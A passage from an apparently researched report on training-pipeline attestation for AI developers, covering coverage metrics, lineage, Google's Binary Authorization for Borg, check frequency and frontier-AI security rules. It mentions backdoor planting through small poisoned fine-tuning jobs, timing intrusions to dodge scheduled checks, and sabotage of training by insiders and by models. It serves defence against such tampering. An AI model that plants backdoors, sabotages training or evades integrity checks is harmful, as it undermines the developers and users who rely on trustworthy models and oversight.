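|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 10 | 900,000 | 10 | 900,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-training | 90 | 60,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| Data preparation and evaluation | 900 | 40,000 | 760 | 35,000 | 570 | 25,000 |
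| Total | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 810 (81%) | 975,000 (97.5%) | 600 (60%) | 55,000 (5.5%) |

Weighting raises coverage at the policy standard from 81% to 97.5%, because all ten pre-training jobs meet that standard. It lowers coverage at the hardware standard from 60% to 5.5%, because pre-training ran on an older cluster that can't attest its machines. A company that published only the higher figure for each standard would report 97.5% and 60%.

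The most worrying row also barely affects the compute-weighted figure. Of the 90 post-training jobs, 50 fail the policy standard, but they used only 2% of the GPU-hours. In an unofficial benchmark run, Konishi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on eight GPUs in about 28 minutes. That is 3.8 GPU-hours, or 0.0004% of the company's total. Souly and colleagues made a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger by fine-tuning it on a small number of poisoned examples, so a job of this size could plausibly plant a backdoor in a model that took 900,000 GPU-hours to train.

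GPU-hours measure how much compute a job used, which is a poor guide to the harm it could do, but they are useful for finding large undeclared runs. The company should report coverage separately for each stage to judge how well the pipeline is protected, and it should not exempt jobs below a certain size.

### Lineage coverage

A customer wants to know about a specific model and everything that went into it, rather than about the average job. Lineage coverage is the share of released models whose ancestor steps are all attested, so one unattested step anywhere in a model's history excludes that model from the numerator.

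Suppose 12 steps lead to each released model, and each step has a 95% chance of being attested, independently of the others. The share of models with a complete chain is then

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

Although 95% of the steps are attested, only about 54% of models would have a complete chain. For 95% of models to have one, the company would have to attest about 99.6% of steps.

The independence assumption is convenient but unrealistic. If all the gaps fall on the same 5% of models, lineage coverage is 95%. If no model has more than one gap, it is 40%, because 12 × 5% = 60% of models have a gap. The same step coverage can therefore give a lineage coverage anywhere from 40% to 95%, so the company has to trace the actual chains to measure it.

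Shared ancestors can push the figure outside that range. If ten released models all descend from one base model with an unattested pre-training run, lineage coverage is zero, even if every later step is attested. For the same reason, no model the company trained that month has a complete chain at the hardware standard. The company has hardware evidence for 60% of its jobs, but none for pre-training.

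SLSA deliberately does not require coverage of the whole chain, because that would force everyone to start with the earliest components, which are often the least risky, and would block progress on later ones. This is sensible for a rating scheme meant to attract many projects. But a developer controls most of its own chain and can report lineage coverage alongside the ratings of single jobs.

The calculation needs a few rules:

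- **Links.** Two steps are connected only if the output digest of one matches an input digest of the next.
- **Merged models.** If the company averages the weights of two models, both histories count.
- **Outside models.** If the chain begins with another developer's model, the company should state that it stops there. Calling the chain complete would imply knowledge of someone else's training run.
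- **Evaluations.** An evaluation changes no weights, but it may decide which checkpoint survives. Such evaluations belong in the chain. In the DVC pipelines, evaluation results were the most likely to be out of date when reused.
- **Release.** *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, requires reliable lineage to show that the data, code, settings and model approved during validation match those in production. The chain therefore has to extend to the deployed files.

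### Finding the true denominator

If the company counts only the jobs its attestation system knows about, coverage will look close to 100%. The denominator has to come from records that exist whether or not a job was attested.

The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, has the most convenient list of jobs. The company can match its job numbers with those in the provenance statements to find the jobs that have no attestation. An attestation with no matching job is more urgent, because someone may have forged it or run the job elsewhere.

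Even when coverage is calculated from the scheduler's list, it depends on whether requests or tasks are counted. Researchers often submit an array, a single request that launches many similar tasks. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), a study of a Harvard computing cluster, counts such requests and their tasks separately. Users ran 7,088,836 jobs in less than four weeks when every task is counted. Suppose a company attests one array of 901 tasks and leaves 99 single jobs unattested. Its coverage is 90% by task and 1% by request.

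Some work never reaches the scheduler, for example when an engineer logs in to a server and starts a program by hand. The GPUs' activity records can reveal it. The company should compare them with the scheduler's records machine by machine and hour by hour. Comparing only the monthly totals could hide the problem, because idle reserved hours in one place could cancel out unrecorded work in another. Jobs often reserve GPUs that they barely use. In the cluster that Konishi and colleagues studied, the median job on one server kept its GPUs only 23.4% busy.

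If the comparison finds 40,000 GPU-hours of activity on GPUs that the scheduler listed as free, the denominator rises to 1,040,000 GPU-hours and coverage at the policy standard falls from 97.5% to 93.75%. The missing hours are only 3.8% of the total, but they would be enough for more than 10,000 fine-tuning jobs of 3.8 GPU-hours each.

Records from outside the training team are better still, because an intruder who controls the training platform may also be able to edit the scheduler's log. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that frontier developers are likely to track compute closely for budgeting, and that the main difficulty is sorting it by purpose. If the company rents its machines, the provider has its own count of the compute used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud providers already have enough data to estimate how much compute a job used and whether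 it was training or inference.

#### When the developer is the suspect

A regulator who doesn't trust the developer can't rely on the developer's logs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, describe how an inspector could compare declared work with the total use of the chips. The inspector counts active chip-hours, for example with electricity meters on the servers, and then calculates how many of them the declared jobs explain:

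chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculations. The inspector has to assume a high value, or the developer could run more efficiently than assumed and secretly use the spare hours. But a high value makes honest developers look suspicious. In benchmark runs of the same model by Konishi and colleagues, utilisation ranged from 35.9% to 41.2%, depending on the number of servers and the training setup. An inspector who assumed 41.2% for the 35.9% run would leave about 13% of its honest chip-hours unexplained.

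Repeated calculations cause a similar error. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the operations from power use and limiting how much repetition is allowed, or checking whether each job's pattern of power use fits its description. Both methods need more research.

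With errors of this size, the comparison can expose a large secret training run but not a small one. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to workloads that run on thousands of chips over several months. A fine-tuning job of 3.8 GPU-hours is far below that scale, so the company itself has to find it by matching individual jobs.

### Exceptions, retries and resumed checkpoints

Every month some jobs fail, some stop early and some run under an exception. The company should decide in advance how to count these jobs, because the counting rules can change the coverage figure more than any improvement in security.

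**Failed jobs and retries.** In the cluster that Konishi and colleagues studied, 16.9% of jobs failed, but these used only 0.3% of GPU time. If 169 of the company's 1,000 jobs failed and none of them met policy, leaving them out would raise coverage from 81% to 97% (810 of 831). The company can reasonably exclude a failed attempt that left no files and count only the retry. If the attempt saved a checkpoint or wrote to a shared cache, it should stay in the denominator, because another job may have used those files.

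Cancelled jobs used 73.5% of GPU time in the same cluster. Engineers often set a high maximum length for a run and cancel it once the model stops improving. A cancelled job may well have produced the released model, so excluding these jobs as unfinished would be a serious mistake.

When training resumes from checkpoints, each stretch between restarts should count as a separate step, with the weights and optimizer state it loaded as inputs. An attestation for the last stretch does not cover the earlier ones. If a pre-training run restarts 20 times, the 12 steps in the earlier example become 32, and with 95% coverage per step, only 19% of models would have a complete chain. That figure assumes gaps are independent, but in practice one platform would probably attest all the stretches or none of them.

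A job allowed to run without evidence under an exception counts in the denominator of the coverage ratio but not in the numerator. If a model descends from such a job, its chain of evidence remains incomplete even after the exception expires.

### A dashboard

The company could monitor all this with a few metrics. Their values come from the invented example where available, and the thresholds are suggestions.

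| Metric | Current value | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at each of the four standards, by stage | 90%, 85%, 81% and 60% overall; 44% of post-training jobs meet policy | 95% meet policy in every stage | Training platform team |
| GPU-hours that meet policy, out of all recorded activity | 93.75% | 98% | Infrastructure team |
| GPU-hours outside the scheduler | 3.8% | 1%, with every case explained | Infrastructure team |
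| Released models with a complete chain, at each standard | 0% at the hardware standard | 100% at the policy standard, or no release | Release manager |
| Attack scenarios stopped, and harmless artifacts held | Not yet tested | Every scenario stopped; false alarms reviewed monthly | Security team |
| Open and expired exceptions | 12 open, 3 expired | None expired | The manager who approved each one |
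| Refusal tests passed | 17 of 18 | All | Security team |
| Artifacts blocked, quarantined and later released | 6, 31 and 24 | None; reviewed monthly | Security team |

Each metric needs one owner who can fix the problems it reveals. P-SSCRM, a catalogue of software supply-chain practices, also calls for someone to be responsible for attestations that tools can't generate automatically (*G.1.3 Produce attestation*). For a training run, such an attestation might state that two people reviewed a change to the data mixture.

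The number of blocked artifacts has no threshold because either a high or a low number can be good. A month without blocks may mean that everyone followed the rules or that the gate was switched off. The dashboard should also show the age of the evidence, which depends on how often the company attests.

#### Exceptions with an expiry date

An exception should name the digest of one artifact, the missing evidence, the reason, the approver and the end date. Someone other than the requester should approve it. Users of pnpm learned why the scope should be narrow when they exempted entire packages to get past one blocked release. After the end date, the gate should reject the artifact automatically, because people can't be relied on to remove old exceptions by hand.

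If the same team renews the same exception every month, the rule may be wrong or the team may need help to comply. The company can spot this by counting renewals separately from new exceptions.

#### Refusal tests

The most direct way to test the gate is to submit an artifact it should refuse. A member of the security team could remove the attestation from a harmless model and try to load the model into a training job. If the job starts, the gate has failed, regardless of the coverage figures. The tests should be unannounced and use every route into the cluster, including direct reads from storage.

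The nine cases of bad evidence above make a good starting set. Each test artifact should break one rule and satisfy all the others, so that no other check refuses it first. In *Empty Intersection*, Jeon (2026) replayed 194,620 database records through a gate with four checks in a row. The first check refused 3,070 records and the other three refused none. This doesn't show that the later three worked, because the refused records never reached them.

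The company also needs to submit properly attested artifacts and confirm that the gate admits them, because a gate that refused everything would pass every refusal test.

Undeclared inputs need another kind of test, because none of the gates that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried caught them. The company can rerun a random sample of reused results and compare the outputs. In a simulation on the DVC pipelines, rerunning 10% and declaring only the missing inputs found this way reduced outdated results by at most 22%. Switching a pipeline to automatic declarations after the first missing input was found reduced them by up to 55%. It is therefore better to treat a failed comparison as a sign that the declarations are unreliable in general.

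### Does a coverage target invite easy attestations?

If managers reward a high coverage figure, staff will produce it in the easiest way. In the invented example, the company could raise coverage from 81% to 95% by attesting the remaining 140 data-preparation and evaluation jobs, but the 50 post-training jobs that fail the policy standard would be just as exposed. A team could also meet the weakest standard with a script that writes unsigned statements, which are enough for SLSA's build level 1.

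Jeon measured something similar in a working data system, where two automatic checks had been reporting success based on values the system itself had generated. To fix this, Jeon labelled records by their origin. A broader set of labels raised the share of labelled records from 36.1% to 98.4%, but neither check's result changed. Together, the two checks read only 32 records, none of which was newly labelled.

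Jeon was testing his own earlier recommendations on one system with two decisions, and the system had nothing to do with model training, so the result can't show how often coverage fails to help. But it does show that coverage can rise by more than 60 percentage points without affecting any decision the evidence was supposed to inform. Jeon also cites a study of 31,000 software test suites by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found only a low to moderate link between the amount of code tested and the number of faults found after controlling for the number of tests. They advised against using test coverage as a quality target.

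The objection applies to any single percentage, but the company can answer much of it by also reporting depth and refusals. Results for all four standards would expose a batch of empty statements, since these would raise only the first figure. Lineage coverage depends on the steps behind released models, so easy attestations for unrelated jobs can't improve it. Refusal tests show whether the evidence affects what enters the cluster.

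Staff can manipulate these figures too, for example by submitting obviously bad artifacts to increase the number of blocks, or by splitting the release process so that fewer steps count as ancestors. The security team should therefore choose the refusal tests without involving the platform team. The dashboard should show any change to the counting rules next to the figure it affects, and the old calculation should continue for a few months.

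## How often to attest: Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Jobs, machines and policies change after someone has checked them, so a coverage figure can be out of date within a day. A developer therefore also has to choose which events trigger a new attestation and how long old evidence remains acceptable. Google combines both kinds of check on Borg, the internal system that assigns its jobs to machines. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that Borg handles more than four billion containers a week. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) decides which code may run there. Google (2019) published the first paper on BAB and later turned its main ideas into SLSA.

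### A policy for each service

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes BAB, a system meant to stop a single employee, or someone using an employee's stolen account, from running unreviewed code that can reach user data. On the usual route to production, a second engineer reviews most code changes, and an isolated build system compiles the code and signs its provenance. Borg then runs the program under a service identity, an account that belongs to the service rather than to a person. Other services use this identity to decide which data the job may read.

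The owners of each service write a policy for its identity. By default, the policy has three requirements:

- The provenance must trace the container image to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code must come from a specified place in the source repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed it.
- The job's configuration, including any command-line settings, must go through the same review.

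Changing the policy also requires a review. The last requirement would stop an engineer from quietly overriding a training setting at launch.

A service without access to sensitive data may have a policy that requires only traceable code, or may switch BAB off. Other services can occasionally get an exception. Every Borg service must have a policy, so the share of services with one would be 100% even if many policies required nothing. Google's description doesn't include the number of services that have switched BAB off.

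### Blocking, auditing and overriding

When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller uses BAB to check whether the job meets the policy. If it does, the controller issues the certificate the job uses to prove its identity. Otherwise the job does not start, even if the person who submitted it has permission to launch jobs.

A check that every job must pass has to be quick. In a book chapter on deploying code, Google describes an early version of its check that used a file's digest to look up its provenance in a database. Many builds produce an empty file, so the digest of the empty file had millions of records, and checking them took several orders of magnitude longer than the 100-millisecond target. Google now recommends sending the provenance along with the artifact.

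Some services opt out of blocking, with a justification. Long (2021), in *How to Ensure Software Provenance. Just like Google*, also lists a deploy-time audit mode, which recorded violations without blocking the job. Google's current description omits this mode. Lees and Chuvakin recall that Google began with this kind of monitoring and found that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically monitors only briefly to test the rules, then enforces them.

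In an emergency, a developer can bypass the check with a special flag and a written justification. BAB logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google's book chapter recommends keeping such overrides rare, because auditors can't pick out a malicious one among hundreds of routine ones. It also describes systems that "fail open", letting jobs through when the checking service is unavailable.

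Later checks are meant to catch what these exceptions let in. At least once a day, BAB compares the jobs that Borg has started with the current version of their policies. If a job no longer complies, BAB notifies the service's owners, who have to deal with it. Google had to combine three sets of logs for this, because a job request refers to software packages and reserved resources that Borg records elsewhere. As described, the check re-evaluates recorded code and configuration without measuring the running program again. If an intruder altered a job's memory after launch, the records would stay the same, so the check would not detect the change.

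Google makes an exception for training because it considers human review before deployment a poor fit for the iterative development of machine-learning code. It uses alternative controls instead, which it does not describe. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) add that many training libraries let engineers load new data or code into a job that is already running, which a check at launch can't cover. Chaudhuri and colleagues nevertheless claim that BAB and SLSA address nearly every risk in their paper. This seems too strong, since they also report that Google was still adopting SLSA for its models. The sandbox they recommend is a better answer, since it blocks every input missing from a declared list and records everything the job reads.

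### The version in Google Cloud

Google sells a related service, Binary Authorization, to customers who run containers on its Kubernetes platform. Its continuous validation feature corresponds to BAB's daily check. According to Google's *Continuous validation overview*, the feature reviews the images behind all running Pods (groups of containers that run together) at least every 24 hours. It can check whether the images' attestations are still valid, whether a trusted builder made the images, and whether scanners have found new vulnerabilities in them.

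Continuous validation logs violations but does not terminate Pods. It also can't share a policy with the service that blocks deployments, so a customer who wants both has to write two policies and keep them consistent. If someone tightens only the blocking policy, Pods already running will continue under the old rules without a warning to anyone.

Google shut down the original version of the service on 1 May 2025. Google's *Use the image freshness check* still describes the replacement as a preview, and the *Binary Authorization release notes*, which run to July 2026, contain no announcement of general availability. The freshness check measures how long ago an image was uploaded, not the age of the evidence about it.

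### Events and schedules

BAB's launch check is event-driven, while its daily check is periodic. The company from the earlier sections needs both for a training run.

| Trigger | What to attest | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A machine starts | Firmware, operating system and accelerator firmware | Altered start-up software |
| A job starts or resumes | Code, settings, data and evidence from every server | Wrong inputs or an unapproved server |
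| A checkpoint is ready | Digests of the weights and optimizer state, and the position in the data | A later replacement of the checkpoint |
| An engineer changes code or settings during the run | The new values and who approved them | A difference between the declared run and the actual one |
| The company releases a model | Digests of the release files and a link to the final job | A swap between training and release |
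| A fixed interval passes | New machine measurements, and old evidence compared with current policy | Changes that no event announced |

Event-driven checks are efficient because they run only when something is supposed to change. They can also prevent harm. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes a check just before the scheduler gives a machine any work, and a machine that fails gets no customer jobs or user data until it passes. But an intruder who breaks into a running job does not trigger an event, so Google also needs periodic checks to detect the change.

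A new policy can also trigger a check. When Google patches a flaw in its operating system kernel, it issues every machine a new credential that the machine can decrypt only after starting the patched kernel. Google also revokes the old credentials, so a machine that hasn't restarted can no longer take part in its cluster. This is much stronger than logging a warning, but for a long training run it would mean saving a checkpoint, restarting every server and resuming, so Google would probably reserve it for serious flaws.

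### Fresh signatures and old measurements

Evidence is fresh if it is recent enough for the decision that depends on it. The usual test is the random challenge described in section 1, which a replayed answer would fail.

A challenge requires the verifier and the machine to communicate directly, so evidence that other people will read later needs a timestamp instead. Spoczynski and colleagues' Atlas prototype, for example, puts start and expiry times in its attestation tokens. Timestamps depend on a trustworthy clock, and a token remains usable until it expires. If a token lasts 24 hours and an intruder takes over the machine after one hour, the intruder can present the old token for another 23 hours.

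Both methods show when the measurements were signed, not when they were taken. On the last day of a 60-day run, a server can put a new signature on start-up measurements that are almost 60 days old. Repeating the challenge every hour would add little unless something also measures the running system. The verifier should therefore base its age limit on when the measurements were taken.

Reference values can go out of date too. Google stores each machine's signed policy on the machine so the scheduler doesn't depend on a central database. A compromised machine could then present an older policy that still allows vulnerable firmware. To prevent this, Google gives every policy a serial number that it can revoke. The verifier checks this number against a local list, which must be up to date for the protection to work.

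### How long a compromise lasts

Suppose the company checks its machines every T hours and an intruder compromises one at a random moment. The next check is then between 0 and T hours away, so the average wait is T/2. If each check detects the compromise with probability q, independently of the others, the company needs 1/q checks on average. The first comes after T/2 hours and each of the others takes another T hours, so the expected delay is

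T/2 + (1/q − 1) × T = T × (1/q − 1/2).

For daily checks that detect half of all compromises, this gives 24 × 1.5 = 36 hours.

| Time between checks | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 36 hours | 9.5 days |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 9 hours | 57 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 9.5 hours |

These are averages, and some compromises last much longer. At q = 0.5, one compromise in 16 escapes the first four checks, so with daily checks it lasts more than three days.

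A 60-day run attested only at boot has no next check, so the formula doesn't apply. A compromise at a random moment would affect the rest of the run, which is 30 days on average, or 20 times the 36 hours above, and attestation would not detect it before the run ended. Restarting the machines afterwards and measuring them again would reveal altered start-up software, but not a change that existed only in memory.

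The independence assumption is often wrong. A check that never examines the GPU's firmware will miss altered GPU firmware every time. If a check always detects half of all possible compromises and never detects the other half, q is 0.5 on average, but repeating the check will never find the second half. The company can find those only by widening what the check measures.

An attacker may also know the schedule and, if checks run at midnight, alter the job at 00:05 and restore it at 23:55. The company can prevent such planning by making a check equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one ran. With one check a day on average, this raises the expected wait for the next check from 12 to 24 hours, and a one-hour intrusion would still have only about a 4% chance of coinciding with a check. Longer intrusions are easier to catch, as are changes that a TPM has recorded in a register,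 because the record stays there until the machine restarts.

### What to discard

After finding a compromise, the company has to discard all of the cluster's work since the last checkpoint known to be sound, because one compromised server affects all the weights. It also has to discard any other models that started from a discarded checkpoint.

A checkpoint is not necessarily sound just because the machines passed a check after it was saved. If every check catches every compromise, the company can return to the last checkpoint before the most recent pass. At q = 0.5, the intruder may have been there during several passes. If the compromise was equally likely to begin on any day, the chance that it began more than n checks before the failed one is

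(1 − q)ⁿ.

Going back five daily checks lowers this chance to about 3%. With the Olmo 3 example's 1,024 GPUs at $2 an hour each, five days of work cost about $246,000, and one day costs $49,000. If the company attested its machines only at boot, it would have no machine evidence for any later checkpoint and might have to repeat the whole 60-day run, which would cost $2.9 million.

The company also needs to confirm that the older checkpoint is the one it originally saved, by comparing the checkpoint's digest with an attestation stored where the training machines can't change it.

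### Full and light checks

More frequent checks shorten the exposure but also interrupt training more often. Google reports that most failed machine attestations come from faulty software rollouts, not attacks, and it automatically stops a rollout when failures start to rise. Suppose one check in 1,000 fails for a harmless reason. A 60-day run on 128 servers would then have about eight false alarms with daily checks (7,680 in total), and about 184, or three a day, with hourly checks. If each false alarm stopped the run, the company training the model would soon want to turn the checks off.

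Spoczynski and colleagues advise full verification at critical stages and lighter checks in between, because continuous hardware attestation of every component would add significant overhead. They also suggest focusing checks on high-risk operations and adapting them to the organisation. For example, a bank might verify the whole pipeline thoroughly, while a research group might focus on publication. The advice is sensible, but they don't report testing different frequencies, so a developer has to find the right interval by measuring the overhead in its own pipeline.

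The company's full check would verify the evidence from every server, all input digests and the chain of earlier attestations. It should run at the start of a job, after every restart and before release. A light check could collect new measurements from each server and compare each server's loaded settings with those approved at the start.

Atlas can also save time by verifying only from the last known good state instead of rechecking the whole chain. The saved result is valid only under the policy that produced it. If the company learns that an old driver was vulnerable, it has to discard the saved results of checks that accepted that driver, much as BAB rechecks running jobs after a policy change.

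### Cadence metrics

The company can monitor its cadence with four metrics. The thresholds are suggestions for a pre-training run with daily checks.

| Metric | Calculation | Raise an alarm when |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest accepted evidence | Current time minus the time of measurement, for the worst machine in each job | It exceeds 24 hours |
| Share of machines past their interval | Machines without a completed check in the past 24 hours, out of all machines in use | It exceeds zero |
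| Failed and missed checks | Two separate counts, each out of the checks that were due | Any check fails, or one machine misses two in a row |
| Time from failure to action | Time from a failed check until someone isolates the machine or records why it may continue | It exceeds one hour |

The first metric uses the oldest evidence because an average can hide a single machine with much older evidence than the rest. If 999 machines have evidence that is one hour old and one has evidence that is 40 days old, the average age is still below two hours.

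Google Cloud's continuous validation writes no log entry when every image complies, so a day without violations looks the same as a day when the reviews didn't run. Google provides a rule that always fails, and a customer can keep one harmless Pod under it so that each review produces at least one entry. If a day then passes without an entry, the reviews or the logging have stopped.

The time taken to respond to a failed check adds directly to the exposure. With perfect detection, moving from daily to six-hourly checks saves nine hours on average. If the machine's owner takes two days to respond, this reduces the total only from 60 hours to 51. Keeping daily checks but responding within an hour would reduce it to 13 hours. BAB's daily check and Google Cloud's version both rely on people to respond. For a training cluster, the company could instead give each server a credential that expires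 after a day and renew it only after a successful check. A server that failed or missed its check would then lose access automatically, but the training run would need spare servers and recent checkpoints to continue without it.

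## Frontier AI developers: what they are asked to attest and what they disclose

So far the company has chosen its own standard of evidence and schedule. Developers of the most capable models also face outside expectations, most of which concern theft of the weights rather than tampering with training. A measure against theft may do little about tampering, and vice versa. For example, encrypting a checkpoint stops a thief from reading it but gives no evidence about the data that produced it.

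Of the requirements below, only Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is law. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models (text reproduced in *Article 55* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). It took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Providers may rely on the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's drafters call it a voluntary tool in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the Code itself says that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The other texts are guidance: SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST; P-SSCRM; and the security levels proposed in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

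| Requirement | Status | Wording | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Not specified |
| Code, Commitment 6 | Voluntary | "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" | Theft |
| Code, Appendix 4.4 | Voluntary | "checking training data for indications of tampering" | Tampering |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Recommendations | Tasks PO.3.3 and PS.3.2, on attestation and provenance | Tampering |
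| P-SSCRM, task G.1.3 | Voluntary | "an audit trail for every step in the build process" | Tampering |
| RAND, level 3 | Voluntary | "comparison against a baseline system configuration" | Theft |
| RAND, level 4 | Voluntary | "SLSA Level 3 specification for all software used" | Theft |

### The European Code

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code's chairs assumed that this would cover about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models may soon cross the threshold. The Act's explanatory *Recital 115*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, extends cybersecurity protection "if appropriate" to the model's entire lifecycle, which would include training.

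Commitment 6 could cover some tampering, since an intruder who alters a checkpoint has gained unauthorised access. But the detailed measures in Appendix 4 (in Zacherl's unofficial edition, *Code of Practice*, 2025) are mostly meant to prevent theft of the weights. Signatories keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They also use confidential computing "as appropriate", with attested TEEs. The Code doesn't require signatories to use these measures for training attestation, but they could. The registry would help a company find checkpoints without provenance, and the TEEs would supply evidence about the machines.

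Appendix 4.4 explicitly includes sabotage by insiders and by models, but the only measure it lists against sabotage of training is the check on training data. A signatory could do that check by scanning its documents, without recording which files each job loaded. The check would also miss an altered grading program or a malicious package.

The Code exempts a model from Commitment 6 if a more capable model's weights are already public. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little, but much less for tampering, because a backdoor can harm a weaker model's users just as easily.

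The Code contains several deadlines, but none for attestation:

- Signatories check at least every six months who and what may access the weights.
- They update the safety and security report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.
- They report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

The developer sends its safety and security report to the European AI Office, the regulator, with only the redactions that national security laws require. The report describes every security measure and how the measures meet the developer's stated goal, and includes any available reports from outside security reviewers. It doesn't have to state coverage, so a developer could report that it uses attested TEEs without saying whether they protect 5% or 95% of its training.

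Under the Code's separate transparency chapter, signatories keep documentation for ten years after a model's release, check its quality and integrity, and protect it from "unintended alterations". Signed provenance would be a good way to do this, but the Code only encourages signatories to follow established technical standards.

### NIST and P-SSCRM

NIST's profile adds recommendations for AI to its general framework for secure software development. According to a summary by the Printer Working Group (2024), an industry body, the profile covers data sourcing, training, fine-tuning and evaluation. P-SSCRM's *SSDF-AI NIST Secure Software Development Practices for Gen AI* matches the profile's tasks to P-SSCRM's tasks, pairing PO.3.3 with producing attestations and PS.3.2 with delivering provenance and a software bill of materials.

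P-SSCRM's task G.1.3 comes closest to setting a coverage target, because it calls for an audit trail for "every step", which means 100% coverage. It also calls for immutable attestations of where training datasets came from and whether anyone has altered them, with a transparency log to record that the attestations exist.

The task has seven assessment questions, on topics such as tools, storage, record retention and the reasons for self-attestation. None covers the share of steps that have an attestation, so a company that attests one step in ten could answer all seven truthfully and still fall far short of the task.

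### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, and each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. Level 3 should stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. Level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, but RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

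The comparison with a baseline at RAND's level 3 resembles a check against reference values. RAND wants these checks to be "frequent" but gives no interval in its overview of the level. Level 4 adds confidential computing, when available, and requires all software to meet SLSA level 3. That requirement is very ambitious for a training image, because many packages have no provenance at all, as the registry studies found, and having provenance doesn't establish that a package meets SLSA level 3. The company would probably have to rebuild many of its dependencies on its own platform. The experts also disagreed sharply about RAND's levels 4 and 5. Some thought RAND's level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest ones.

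RAND explicitly leaves model integrity out of scope, so a high security level is weak evidence that training was sound. For example, if engineers can reach the weights only through an interface that prevents copying, an insider could not steal them but might still be able to start a fine-tuning job that adds a backdoor.

RAND also leaves out training data, partly because much of it comes from public sources that developers don't control. That lack of control helps anyone who wants to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne write that AI integrity has no framework like RAND's that maps threats and defines security levels. They recommend that NIST develop voluntary guidance, and that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. SLSA's build levels fill only part of the gap, because they don't cover how well a developer protects its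 data or graders.

### What developers disclose

Developers' published safety policies also concentrate on theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy it studied commits the developer to securing the weights of models with more dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the Code with the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These frameworks describe what developers intend to do, so they don't provide a coverage figure, which would describe what developers did recently.

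Some developers publish security certifications and commission outside tests of dangerous capabilities. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds little evidence that outside assurance extends to organisation-wide controls or to compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. A certificate is useful evidence about training only if its scope includes the training cluster.

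*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on Substack, rates the security of frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3. If that is right, these companies are below the level at which RAND expects SLSA level 3 and confidential computing. But an overall rating doesn't show whether a particular developer already uses either one.

Google has disclosed a lot about its methods, and Chaudhuri and colleagues discuss provenance for models and datasets. But outsiders can't calculate coverage without knowing how many services have opted out of Borg's checks.

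A claim can be more useful if outsiders can check it. NVIDIA says it signs every model in its NGC catalogue and specifies the standard it uses, and anyone who downloads a model can look for the signature. The statement covers only signatures, not how NVIDIA or anyone else trained the models.

OpenAI made another kind of useful disclosure when it acknowledged that its safety case, the argument that a training run was safe, had assumed no access to the live internet. An outsider who knows that assumption can see which argument failed, which they could not learn from a statement that 95% of jobs had attestations.

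### Should developers publish their coverage?

The company in the invented example could truthfully report coverage of 97.5% or 5.5% for the same month, so readers can't interpret a published figure without knowing its scope, standard and denominator.

Publishing the full table would also help attackers by showing them that most post-training jobs fail the policy standard and that the pre-training cluster can't attest its machines. A list of open exceptions would help them even more. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly share everything about their defences, and at level 4 it recommends treating details of the weight security system as sensitive. But it warns against leaving security entirely to internal judgement, because one team's unusual view of the risks can have consequences far outside the company.

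The security objection is convincing for current, detailed results but not for the counting rules. An attacker gains little from learning that the company counts all jobs in the scheduler's records, including cancelled ones, and requires a valid signature and an approved builder. Customers need that information to interpret a claim. Insiders may already know where the gaps are, so secrecy protects less against them than against outsiders.

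The company could therefore publish its definitions and whether it met its target, and give the detailed figures to a regulator or auditor. It could release older figures once it had closed the gaps they reveal. The most useful public claim for customers would be about lineage, for example that every step behind a particular released model met the policy standard. Customers would then learn what they mainly want to know, and the company would not have to expose weaknesses in unrelated jobs.

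### How an auditor could check a figure privately

Internal auditors assess a company's controls and report directly to its board, so they don't depend on the approval of the teams they examine. The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for internal assurance and, "as appropriate", external assurance. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Training attestation would fit best among the system audits, which examine matters such as access controls, logging and secure computing.

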